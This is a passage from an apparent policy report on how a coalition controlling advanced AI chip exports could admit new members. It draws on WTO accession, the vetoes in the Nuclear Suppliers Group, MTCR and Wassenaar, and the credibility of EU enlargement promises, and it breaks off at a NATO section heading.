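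The standard alone works badly for two of the three applicants. The equipment maker would lose its sales to the rival power by joining, so it stays out, although the coalition needs its export controls more than anyone else's. The mineral supplier has few chips to register and no machines to control, so it can easily meet the standard and join without promising any minerals. Side deals bring in the equipment maker and secure the minerals. If the applicants' commitments are worth as much to the coalition as they cost the applicants, the coalition collects 65 and pays out 20.

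Bargaining over everything would be riskier. If inspections account for 25 of the host's 40 in compliance costs, the host would gain by offering up to 25 more in investment to avoid them. A founder that wanted the money might agree, while every member would share the risk of smuggled chips. Political favouritism could create the same risk if the coalition admitted an ally with weak customs controls on a promise to improve them later. The coalition should therefore keep the shared security minimum fixed and bargain only over money, minerals and joint work.

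The coalition should also negotiate those side deals as a group. If five members each asked the host for 15, they would demand 75 in total, more than the 60 it would gain by joining, and it would stay out. The WTO reduces this problem by extending each tariff cut to all members, so they don't need to ask for it separately. Minerals and investment don't work this way, because a tonne of gallium promised to one member is no longer available to another.

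Pelc's finding about large markets may not apply to the host. In trade talks, exporters want the applicant to accept tougher terms, because lower tariffs help them sell. Chip companies would want looser terms, since inspections and customer checks could reduce their sales to a big buyer. The host might therefore get lenient terms if chip companies have more influence than security officials, and very strict terms if security officials have more.

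China's WTO accession protocol offers a model for terms that apply only to newcomers. During a new member's first three years, for example, the coalition could be allowed to pause chip deliveries to that member on weaker evidence than it would need against an older one. The newcomer could accept this more easily if its protocol set a date for the whole clause to end, unlike China's non-market-economy clause, part of which stayed in force after the rest expired.

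## Who decides on admission, and what a veto does

WTO members could outvote an objector, though they prefer consensus. Supplier regimes, the informal groups of exporting states that agree on common controls for sensitive goods, have no majority vote, so any member can block an applicant.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which seven governments founded in 1975, covers nuclear goods. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987, covers missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), including some chips. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods. None of the four regimes has a founding treaty. Members agree on guidelines and lists of goods, and each government applies them through its own export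 licences.

### Published factors but no right of entry

The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes the factors its members consider. A newcomer should be able to supply the listed goods or lie on a route they pass through, follow the group's guidelines, and have export controls in law. It should also belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement. IDSA's *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group* reproduces the group's procedure, which lists these as factors to consider "among others", so members can refuse a state that meets all of them or admit one that does not. France had not yet joined the NPT when it helped found the group.

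MTCR members consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation and whether it enforces its export controls effectively. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, teams from four member states visit the applicant's capital. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as open to any state that meets its criteria, but every existing member must agree to admit the applicant.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG, 2026) had 48 members in May 2026, and the MTCR has 35. Wassenaar has grown from 33 founders to 42 members in thirty years, the head of its secretariat said in August (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). None of the three has admitted a member since 2017. The last state to join the NSG was Serbia in 2013, and India was the last to join both the MTCR, in 2016, and Wassenaar, in 2017.

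### Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply

The NSG also sets conditions for selling nuclear goods to any buyer, member or not. The most important condition concerns safeguards, the inspections and record checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Until 1992, a supplier could sell a reactor to a country that accepted inspections of that reactor alone. Since then, NSG members have agreed to supply reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear goods to a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material.

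Under the older rule, a country could run its inspected reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons without breaking any promise about the imports. Similarly, an operator could put its newly imported chips in an inspected data centre with acceptable customers, then rent its older chips elsewhere to a barred company. A full-scope rule for AI would require a country to open all its large data centres to inspection before it received any controlled chips.

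NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes two exceptions to the 1992 rule. Members may supply what an existing plant needs to run safely, and they may honour contracts made on or before 3 April 1992. Russia used the safety exception to justify sending fuel to an Indian power plant. China has cited pre-1992 agreements for its reactor sales to Pakistan.

### India's applications

India's 1974 nuclear test led to the founding of the NSG. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, recounts how India later came to seek to join a group it had long condemned as a cartel.

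India could not meet the NPT factor without disarming. The treaty recognises only states that tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India would have to join as a state without nuclear weapons. The same definition also made India subject to the full-scope safeguards rule. But by the 2000s the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China, and in 2008 it pressed the other NSG members to make an exception.

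The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to a waiver for India. Under the waiver, set out in the group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), members may sell nuclear goods to India for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. India's military facilities are not subject to inspection. In return, India's commitments included separating its civil and military facilities and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests.

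The waiver gave India most of the practical benefits of membership. India has since signed nuclear agreements with at least ten supplier states, and because members could withdraw the waiver only by consensus, any member friendly to India can block its withdrawal. In the earlier joining condition, the waiver raised India's outside option almost to the value of membership. This weakened the members' bargaining position, because they had little trade left to offer in exchange for further commitments. India would still gain status and a say in the rules by joining.

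India applied to the MTCR in June 2015, and Italy blocked it that October, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. Press reports linked Italy's objection to a dispute over two Italian marines, whom India had detained on suspicion of killing two fishermen. The second marine went home in May 2016, and India joined in June. If the reports are right, Italy used its veto as leverage in a criminal case unrelated to missiles. Nine other countries had applied in 2015, and members admitted none of them that year.

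Wassenaar members admitted India in December 2017, although their criteria mention adherence to the NPT. Russia and the United States supported India's application. India joined the Australia Group in January 2018. China belongs to neither group.

India has made no progress toward joining the NSG, where China has a veto. It applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a few days later with Chinese encouragement. ARY News' *China rejects bending rule for India to join nuclear club* reports that Wang Qun, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, called NPT membership "a pillar" at the group's meeting in Seoul that June. This treats NPT membership as compulsory, though the group's own procedure lists it as a factor to consider. China also proposed that members agree on principles for all applicants outside the treaty before considering individual states.

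Reuters' *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club* names New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents alongside China. Dawn reported that most of the hold-outs wanted criteria that applied equally to everyone instead of a "tailor-made" solution for a US ally. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group who now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that could apply to all future candidates. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the proposal favoured India over Pakistan.

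By November 2024, according to Hibbs, a significant number of suppliers, including some that officially supported India in principle, did not want to admit either country yet. One official complained that India had been "difficult" inside the other regimes. In 2026 India was still collecting endorsements. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" during a visit by Prime Minister Modi, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

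India's record suggests that the published factors matter less than whether a member has a reason to object. Staying outside the NPT did not keep India out of Wassenaar, and Italy's objection ended without any known change in India's missile policy. But China's argument at the NSG has some merit, because admitting a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would weaken the claim that states gain by joining it. Several governments with no rivalry with India have made the same point.

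### China inside one group and outside another

China joined the NSG in 2004, twelve years after it joined the NPT as a recognised nuclear-weapon state. It applied to the MTCR the same year, but members did not reach consensus. It has remained a voluntary adherent, meaning it says it follows the guidelines but is not a member.

The difference probably arose because at least one MTCR member distrusted China's record on missiles. Washington had complained for years about missile-related sales by Chinese companies. General hostility to China is a less likely explanation, because nearly all MTCR members were also in the NSG. The admission criteria therefore probably mattered more here than in India's dispute with Italy, but members discuss applications in confidence, so outsiders cannot know who objected or why.

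China's 2004 admission to the NSG gave it a veto over India's application twelve years later. India can now block China from the MTCR. If either India or Pakistan entered the NSG alone, it could keep the other out indefinitely. An AI coalition would face the same problem if its likely candidates included rivals, because the first to join could block the other.

### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

Consensus also governs what members do after admission, including which goods they control. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to Wassenaar's control lists. It has also kept out Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, although Montenegro already follows the group's rules.

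The other members have no procedure for expelling Russia, and Russia would have to consent to its own removal anyway. Russia stays in partly for status and partly to veto proposals that could harm its interests, according to an analysis reported in WorldECR (2024). The Australia Group, the only one of the four regimes without Russia, was able to condemn the invasion strongly.

Wassenaar still functions in part. In December 2025 its members updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes and removed some temperature sensors, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also continued to exchange information on arms transfers. Russia has apparently let through changes that do little harm to its interests, while members have had to address some of the technologies that matter most for AI outside the arrangement.

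Their workaround is for like-minded governments to agree on a control and write it into their own laws without a Wassenaar decision. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted controls on items first proposed inside Wassenaar. Several EU governments began with national lists. In November 2025 the EU added such items to its common list for the first time, in a new "500 series" described in Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The series covers quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, among other fields. The United Kingdom adopted similar controls a month later, as Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* had said it would.

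EU law ties the common list to decisions of the supplier regimes. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes how the Commission has also used its powers to reflect commitments that EU states made, as Wassenaar members, to control additional items uniformly. Even if Russia blocks a control in Wassenaar, the other members can still promise one another to apply it.

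The EU's 2026 additions to the series include equipment for making and inspecting the masks that carry chip patterns in extreme ultraviolet lithography, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). They took effect on 20 November (AEB, *Check your material master*, 2026).

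The workaround took time and leaves gaps. The first EU list of this kind came more than three and a half years after the invasion. Twenty-six EU countries and the United Kingdom belong to Wassenaar, so the new lists bind 27 of its 42 members. Some of the others, such as the United States and Japan, have adopted comparable controls, but a buyer can still look for a supplier in a country that has not. Governments must also keep their separate lists consistent as the technology changes, which was unnecessary when they relied on the common list.

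Consensus has had a similar effect on talks about AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a November 2026 conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The participants agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status.

### The arithmetic of a veto

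Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to an applicant, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of members, which is about 82% with 10 members and 38% with 48. Under a two-thirds rule, one objection would not block admission.

| Members | Chance of passing by consensus | Objections needed to block under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
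| 10 | 82% | 4 |
| 35, as in the MTCR | 49% | 12 |
| 42, as in Wassenaar | 43% | 15 |
| 48, as in the NSG | 38% | 17 |

When any member can veto an applicant, each admission lowers the next applicant's chances, even if members are no more likely to object than before. If each member independently has a 2% chance of objecting, an applicant to a group of 10 has an 82% chance of admission. To keep that chance the same in a group of 48, each member's chance of objecting would have to fall to about 0.4%. The European Leadership Network (2023) makes the same point about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which needs more suppliers to follow its rules, but consensus gets harder with each state it admits.

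If each member had a 2% chance of objecting, an applicant would almost never fail under a two-thirds rule. Blocking it would take at least four objections among 10 members, a chance of about 1 in 33,000, or at least 17 among 48, a chance of less than one in a quadrillion. The rule still stops an applicant that many members distrust. If each of 48 members had a 50% chance of objecting, the applicant would nearly always fail both a two-thirds vote and a consensus vote. At 25%, it would pass a two-thirds vote 93% of the time and a consensus vote about once in a million.

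Members' objections are not independent. Allies consult each other, and small states may drop an objection if a powerful one presses them or if they would otherwise stand alone. The United States applied that kind of pressure before the 2008 waiver. If 48 members formed six blocs of eight, each voting as one, and each bloc had a 2% chance of objecting, the applicant's chance of passing by consensus would be 89%, compared with 38% if each member had an independent 2% chance of objecting.

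Relying on another member's veto can also hide opposition. As long as China is certain to object to India's admission, a government with milder doubts can express support in principle and leave the veto to Beijing. In 2016 India had six known opponents, far short of the 17 needed to block it under a two-thirds rule, but some of the other 42 members might have voted no if their votes had counted.

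Members also carry their positions over from one year to the next. India has been waiting since 2016 because the same governments have kept the same objections. If members decided afresh each year, an applicant with a 38% chance at each yearly meeting would have less than a 1% chance of failing ten times in a row. When an applicant has a determined rival inside the group, the size of the membership hardly matters. If one member is 90% likely to object, the applicant's chance of admission cannot exceed 10%, however friendly the others are.

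A two-thirds rule would stop a lone rival from vetoing a newcomer. But members of a supplier regime carry out the group's decisions through national licences, so an outvoted government can refuse to sell to the newcomer. It can also share less information with the whole group. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* suggests majority or two-thirds voting only for some matters. Existing members would have to agree by consensus to change the voting rule.

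### Four admission rules for an AI coalition

The fastest rule is admission by founder's invitation, where one government, or a few, decides whom to admit. Pax Silica comes close to this in practice, since Washington negotiates the bilateral deals that follow a signature. The rule suits a coalition whose main reward is American chips, because the United States can refuse an export licence whatever the other members want. But the other members have no formal say, even if a newcomer could leak technology they have shared. Candidates may also be less sure of the promised benefit, because it depends on the goodwill of one government, which may change after an election.

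Consensus is easier to defend when members share secrets, such as unpublished test results or access to model weights. A careless newcomer puts all of them at risk, and a government that had been outvoted might stop sharing. A veto also reassures smaller founders that a large partner will not fill the coalition with its allies. The EU and NATO give every member a veto over enlargement too. But a veto lets any member block an applicant over an unrelated dispute, as Italy apparently did. The coalition could require objectors to give written reasons and renew their objections every year. That might embarrass a government with a private grievance, but it would not have stopped China, which states its objection to India openly.

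With a weighted vote, members that contribute more have more votes. Suppose the largest chip supplier has 40 votes, two medium-sized members have 20 each, two small ones have 10 each, and admission needs 70 of the 100. The largest supplier can block an applicant alone. The two medium-sized members can block one together, but the two small members cannot. Only the state whose cooperation the coalition needs most therefore has a veto of its own. The weights are hard to agree on. A chip designer would want to count sales, a country with large data centres would want to count computing power, and either measure could be out of date within a few years.

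Technical certification with a political override would put the burden of persuasion on an applicant's opponents. Independent assessors would check the applicant's export law, customs controls and data centre inspections against published criteria by a fixed date. A state that passed would become a member unless, say, a third of the existing members voted against it within 90 days. The MTCR's visiting teams already do some of this assessment, but their findings only inform the members' decision. Under an override rule like this, Montenegro could probably have joined Wassenaar despite Russia's opposition, and applicants would have a good reason to improve their controls.

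Assessors can judge whether a state controls its exports, but not whether it will side with a rival in a crisis, so members need the override. The number of votes it requires matters, because if one is enough, the coalition is back to admitting states by consensus. Certification also can't settle disagreements about what membership should require. Inspecting India's export controls could not have settled whether a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT belongs in the NSG. An AI coalition may face a similar dispute over a state that protects American chips well but also belongs to WAICO, and its founders should write the answer into the criteria before such a state applies.

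For a coalition that shares both chips and secrets, the most workable of these rules seems to be certification followed by a vote in which only the main supplier has a veto. This protects the supplier's interests, which the coalition could not override anyway, and means fewer members can block an applicant over an unrelated grievance. Members with especially sensitive information could still decide for themselves whether to share it with a newcomer.

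The founders don't have to use their admission rule for every other decision. Much of the trouble at Wassenaar comes from requiring consensus on applicants, control lists and Russia's membership. A coalition could require consensus to admit a state but only a two-thirds majority to add a chip to its control list, and it could exclude a member from votes on its own suspension. It could also bar a newcomer from voting on its rival's application. Some observers have proposed this for India and Pakistan in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although Hibbs warns that it would compromise the group's consensus rule. An AI coalition could write such limits into its founding text, before members have vetoes they would have to give up.

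## Keeping the promised reward credible, as in EU enlargement

Whatever admission rule a coalition adopts, a candidate usually has to change its laws before it receives any benefits. A government that doubts the members will keep their promise has little reason to make those changes. The European Union has offered the prospect of membership to more than 20 states since 1993, and political scientists have studied closely when the offer changed those states' behavior.

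### How a state joins the EU

At a summit in Copenhagen in 1993, EU leaders set the conditions for membership. A candidate needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU, and it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, chiefly the body of EU law known as the acquis. The leaders added that the EU must be able to absorb new members, a condition no candidate can meet through its own reforms.

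A country applies, the European Commission gives an opinion, and the member governments decide whether to recognise the country as a candidate and later whether to start talks. Candidates have to adopt all of EU law, so the talks are mostly about timing. They cover 33 chapters, such as taxation and food safety. The EU sets benchmarks for opening and closing each chapter, for example a new procurement law or a record of convictions for corruption. The chapters on courts, rights and policing open first and close last, which gives the Commission years to see whether reforms hold. Chapters close only "provisionally", because nothing is final until both sides have agreed on everything (The Brussels Times, *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed*, 2026).

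The EU adopted its current accession method in 2020, after France had blocked new talks and demanded changes. The method groups the negotiating chapters into six clusters, and the EU opens a whole cluster at a time, starting with the "fundamentals", such as courts and public administration. If a candidate undoes its reforms, the EU can pause the talks, reopen closed chapters or cut funding.

Each step toward accession needs the agreement of all 27 member governments. A government can object at any of the six cluster openings and 33 chapter closures, 39 decisions in all, not counting those on candidate status and the start of talks. If each government had a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting each time, the chance of getting through all 39 decisions without an objection would be about 35%. Every member must then ratify the accession treaty.

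### Promises and threats

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restate the external incentives model. A government meets the EU's conditions if it expects the reward to outweigh the domestic downsides of adopting them. It is more likely to comply when the reward is large and close, and when the conditions are clear enough for officials to know what to do. It must also believe the EU's promise to deliver the reward if it complies and the EU's threat to withhold the reward if it does not.

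The joining condition used earlier for a candidate's choice included only the promise. To include the threat as well, let p be the chance of getting the reward after complying and q the chance of getting it anyway. Leaving aside the other terms, a government complies if

(p − q)B > C

With a benefit B of 100 and a cost C of 40, a government complies if its chance of getting the reward is 0.8 when it complies (p) and zero when it doesn't (q), because complying raises its expected benefit by 80. If q rises to 0.5, complying adds only 30, which is less than the cost, so the government doesn't comply. The same happens if q stays at zero but p falls to 0.3. The EU can therefore lose its influence by rewarding states that have not reformed or by failing to reward those that have.

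Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier point out that the EU's bargaining power makes its threat to exclude a candidate more credible but its promise to admit one less credible. The EU needs any one candidate much less than the candidate needs the EU, so it can easily refuse a state that has not reformed, but a state that has reformed may suspect that the EU will not bother to admit it. As talks advance and both sides invest more in them, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so. Disagreement among member governments weakens both, as does a rival power that offers a similar reward on easier terms.

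Some conditions are much harder for governments to accept than others. In the eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, fear of losing power stopped some governments from accepting democratic conditions, but it rarely kept them from adopting ordinary market regulation.

The main rival account is that reform comes from persuasion: officials adopt EU rules because, after years of meetings with people they respect, they come to think the rules are right. On this account, they adopt the rules more readily if they see the EU as legitimate and the rules as fair. Governments may also copy rules that seem to work elsewhere, without any pressure. If persuasion drives reform, a doubtful promise of membership should do little harm as long as officials keep meeting.

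### Evidence from 36 countries

Judith Kelley compared the two accounts in *Ethnic Politics in Europe* (2004), using statistics and case studies of policy towards ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania. She compared governments' responses when international organisations used only persuasion with their responses when membership also depended on changing policy. Membership incentives led to most of the policy changes, while persuasion often shaped the details. Persuasion alone rarely worked against strong domestic opposition. Latvia and Estonia, for example, resisted years of advice to make it easier for stateless children to become citizens, and agreed only in 1998, when they were competing for places in the EU's accession talks.

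Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, tested the incentives account on 36 countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean between 1988 and 2004. They classified what the EU offered each country each year, from nothing through partnership and association to membership, and how credible the offer was. They compared these offers with each country's political rights four years later, on a scale from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy) based on Freedom House ratings. Their controls included income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours.

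The table gives estimates from the 2007 conference draft *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, which used 388 yearly observations. Each number is the difference in points on political rights from countries to which the EU offered nothing.

| EU offer | Credibility | All differences, between countries and over time | Changes within the same country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Low | 0.9 | −0.2 |
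| Partnership | High | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Association | Low | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| Association | High | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Membership | Low | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Membership | High | 3.2 | 1.2 |

In the simplest comparison, a credible offer of membership is associated with a gain of more than three points, half the scale. The within-country estimate is a little over one point, which is still substantial. It is a better guide to what an offer changes because it leaves out lasting differences between countries such as Slovenia and Syria. The smaller rewards had no consistent effect unless the EU offered at least a credible association agreement.

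These estimates are stronger evidence that the size of the reward matters than that its credibility does. Once the EU had offered membership, making the offer credible added only 0.1 or 0.2 points. Credibility mattered more in other versions of the test. For example, when the outcome was civil liberties instead of political rights, only a credible offer of membership had a statistically significant effect. The EU also made its firmest offers to countries it already considered promising, and the four-year gap and the controls only partly correct for this.

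Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's 2017 paper reviewed later studies, including some of their own, and put much more weight on credibility. The published version of *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* likewise singles out credibility as a crucial condition. Turkey and the Western Balkans were in principle offered the same reward as the eastern European countries before them, but their governments had more to lose by meeting the EU's conditions, and many doubted that the EU would ever admit them. In a 2015 survey, 51% of people in the EU opposed further enlargement. Freedom House ratings for the region improved until 2009, stagnated and then fell from 2013. However, the conditions became harder to meet as doubts about membership grew, so regional averages cannot separate the two effects. Individual countries are more informative.

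### Slovakia, Turkey and North Macedonia

Slovakia had the same offer of EU membership before and after its government changed in 1998. In 1997, the European Commission found that Slovakia, under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar, was the only one of ten eastern European applicants to fail on democracy, and EU leaders left it out of the first round of talks. Mečiar did not reform, since sharing power with the opposition and the Hungarian minority would have weakened his position. His party came first in the September 1998 election but found no coalition partners. The new government included the Hungarian minority's party and passed a minority language law in 1999. Talks began in February 2000, and Slovakia joined in May 2004, on the same day as countries that had started negotiating nearly two years earlier.

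Both the EU's threat and its promise were credible, since it excluded Slovakia under Mečiar and opened talks soon after the government changed. Mečiar did not change course in response to either. Exclusion may have helped his opponents by showing voters what they were losing under his rule, but voters had other reasons to want him gone. An outside reward seems to work mainly through politicians who can accept its conditions without serious political harm to themselves.

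The promise of EU membership became less credible for Turkey over time. The EU recognised it as a candidate in 1999, and over the next few years Turkey abolished the death penalty and reduced the army's role in politics. The AKP, which won power in 2002, had its own reasons to limit the army and the old state elite, so the reforms were easier for it than they would have been for earlier governments. Accession talks opened in 2005, but by then politicians in several EU countries openly opposed Turkish membership on any terms. Turkey also refused to extend its customs union to Cyprus, which had joined the EU in 2004. Vetoes, mostly from Cyprus and France, eventually froze about half the negotiating chapters.

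Turkish reform became selective after 2005 and reversed after 2010. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard this as the clearest case of the EU losing influence because its promise of membership was failing. The AKP had also grown stronger at home by then and needed European rules less for protection from the army, so adopting them became politically harder while the promise was losing credibility. Some cooperation continued in networks of officials even when membership looked remote, which fits the persuasion account. The accession talks have been stalled since 2018.

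North Macedonia's case is harder to explain by the growing burden of compliance alone, because it met a very difficult demand and still did not get the reward. It applied as Macedonia in 2004 and became a candidate in 2005. From 2009 the Commission recommended opening talks, but Greece, which has a region of the same name, blocked them. The country's adoption of EU rules slowed after 2010, except for a short burst in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue with the EU seemed likely to end the dispute. The timing is good evidence that the government was responding to the promise.

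North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to satisfy Greece. France then held up accession talks until the EU had revised its method for conducting them, and in November 2020 Bulgaria blocked them over history and language. Under a compromise of July 2022, North Macedonia must add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution before it can open its first cluster of negotiating chapters. In its 2026 report, the Commission found that the country had made no attempt to do so, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). The enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said that the country was better prepared but that "the handbrake" was still on.

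President Gordana Siljanovska complained in November that the process does not sufficiently guarantee that meeting the agreed conditions will bring real progress, according to Republika English's *Siljanovska* (2026). Her worry is reasonable after 2019, since a country cannot easily reverse a change to its name or constitution. To get around this, the prime minister has suggested amending the constitution with effect only after all EU members have ratified his country's accession treaty, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). The concession and the reward would then arrive together, but Bulgaria would have to trust him for years, which it has no need to do because it can veto accession. By December, the two sides were treating an action plan on minority rights as a test of trust before any amendment, according to Jutarnji list's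 *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026).

### Opening the market in stages

One way to keep a distant reward credible is to give part of it early. Under staged accession, a candidate gets access to parts of the EU's market and funds as it completes reforms, rather than all at once when it joins. Two think tanks, the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade, published a detailed template for this in 2021. The Commission would score each candidate, and a higher score would bring more money and a larger role in EU meetings. New members would at first have no veto, which might reassure governments that fear adding another veto. The EU has not adopted the template, but it has taken up part of the idea under the name "gradual integration".

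Its main instrument in the region is the Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which offers six countries up to €6 billion between 2024 and 2027, about two-thirds of it in loans. Republika English's *EU report finds progress in various areas* (2026) lists the plan's four parts: gradual entry to the single market, regional economic integration, fundamental reforms and more financial support. Each government agrees with the Commission on a list of reforms, each with a deadline and a payment. The Commission pays for completed reforms, withholds the money for missed ones and can eventually give it to another country. According to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026), the Commission was reallocating funds in December 2026, and Albania, Montenegro and North Macedonia were due to receive tens of millions of euros by mid-2027.

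North Macedonia can therefore earn money for reforms even while Bulgaria blocks its accession talks. This is probably the plan's most useful feature, because the money remains a credible reward when a veto has made membership a less credible one. Market access can work similarly. Eunews reports that Moldova has already joined the EU's common system for bank transfers in euros and its zone without mobile roaming charges. People notice such benefits long before membership.

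Earlier experience suggests that small rewards can work if they come soon and depend on a specific task. The Western Balkan countries adopted EU border and passport rules in return for visa-free travel. Serbia opened a dialogue with Kosovo in 2011 after the EU made further progress depend on it, and the Commission promptly recommended Serbia for candidate status. But Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's results give little reason to expect broad political reform from small rewards that do not lead to membership. The Growth Plan's €6 billion is less than €100 a year per inhabitant, which is unlikely to persuade a government to give up control of the courts. Candidates may also suspect that gradual integration is meant to replace membership, and early payments could then make the promise of membership less believable.

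### Four candidates in late 2026

Enlargement sped up in 2026. In its annual reports of 4 November, the Commission proposed one-year "indicative roadmaps" for Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). The roadmaps make the promise of membership more specific, but they are only indicative, and the member governments still have to agree to each step.

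Montenegro is closest to joining, but it has been negotiating for 14 years, since 2012. By 19 November it had provisionally closed 25 of its 33 chapters, four of them that month, and it could close the rest by the end of the year if the members agree. Work on its accession treaty is under way. The New Union Post's *Montenegro inches forward in nail-biting EU negotiations* (2026) puts it slightly behind the Commission's schedule. The article counts ten remaining chapters rather than eight, perhaps because it includes two that the EU settles at the very end.

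Albania has opened all its clusters and met the interim benchmarks on the rule of law, so it can start closing chapters. It hopes to finish in 2027.

Hungary held up accession talks with Ukraine and Moldova until a new Hungarian government removed the last obstacle, and the EU opened the talks on 15 June 2026 (Jozwiak, *With EU Door Finally Open, Ukraine And Moldova Look To Race*). By October, both countries had opened 24 of the 33 chapters (The New Union Post, *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage*, 2026). In November, the Commission judged them ready to open the remaining clusters.

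Moldova and Ukraine had both been passing reforms before they knew whether accession talks would open. This fits poorly with a model in which so much depends on a credible promise. But Moldova's government had won an election on a pro-European programme, so reform was politically easier at home, and Russia's war left Ukraine with no attractive alternative to the EU. The war also gave the EU strong reasons to admit both countries, which make its promise more believable but may weaken its threat to leave out a country whose reforms stall.

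### Making a promise of chips believable

The United States has much the same bargaining position with most chip buyers as the EU has with its candidates. Because it can easily refuse to supply a state that does not comply, that state may doubt that compliance will be enough. Singapore has particular reason to doubt this, because it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025 and came under the new US licence requirement eleven months later. The Declaration did not promise licences, but a government deciding whether to inspect its data centres or turn away Chinese customers will notice how the United States treated an early partner.

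An AI coalition could copy the payment schedule of the Growth Plan. It might release licences for 2,000 chips when a candidate's export control law takes effect, and for 5,000 more when inspectors have checked its chip registry. Both the supplier and the candidate would have a deadline for each instalment. Officials should be able to release each instalment without a new political vote, so that a member with an unrelated grievance could delay full membership but not the chips a candidate had already earned. The schedule would work only if Washington accepted it as a limit on its discretion over licences.

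The idea proposed by North Macedonia's prime minister could also help with political concessions. A candidate might pass a law removing Chinese equipment from certain data centres, to take effect when replacement equipment arrives. The coalition could not use this method for security conditions, because a state has to meet those before it gets the chips.

The EU's record is a poor guide to how much a coalition can get candidates to do by promising them chips. EU membership brings votes, money and access to a huge market, and is normally permanent. Access to chips is a smaller reward, and the supplier can end it by refusing the next licence. It also loses value as new chips appear. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of the older H100, so a promise of H100s would be worth far less to a candidate after a few years of talks.

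This problem is easy to underestimate. To use invented numbers, suppose access to one model of chip is worth 30 in the first year, its value falls by 30% a year as better chips appear, and the supplier has a 10% chance each year of ending access. Each year's expected value is then 63% of the previous year's, and the total over all years, including the first, is about 81.

| Promise | Delivered at once | Delivered after four years |
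|---|---|---|
| One fixed model of chip | 81 | 13 |
| Always the current model | 300 | 197 |

Removing the risk that the supplier ends access would raise the value of the fixed promise only from 81 to 100, while keeping the promise up to date would raise it to 300. A coalition should therefore define the reward relative to the best chips on the market, for example as no more than one generation behind, rather than by model number. It also needs to finish accession talks faster than the EU does.

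Chips have an advantage over EU membership as a reward because buyers keep needing new ones, so the supplier can still withhold them after a state has joined. The conditions can also be easier to meet. A customs law or a chip registry resembles the market regulation that eastern European governments adopted without much trouble, and a modest reward delivered quickly may be enough to secure it. Asking a government to break with China is more like asking Mečiar to share power, and the EU evidence suggests that a few years of chips would seldom be enough.

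## Handling candidates while they wait, as in NATO

A country that publicly applies to join an alliance takes risks before it gains any protection. It has shown the alliance's rival which side it prefers and has begun to pay for reforms, but the members have no obligations to it yet. The rival can punish it with less risk before it joins than after. EU candidates mostly risk disappointment, while candidates for NATO, a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America, can face invasion.

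In the joining condition used earlier, a candidate can begin to bear the burden of compliance (C) and the damage to its ties with the rival (L) when it applies, but it receives the benefit (B) only once it joins. If B is 20 a year, C is 4 and L is 6, a member gains 10 a year and a candidate loses 10, so each year of waiting takes a year of membership to make up. Some candidates may add to their losses by picking quarrels with the rival to prove their loyalty.

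### The Membership Action Plan

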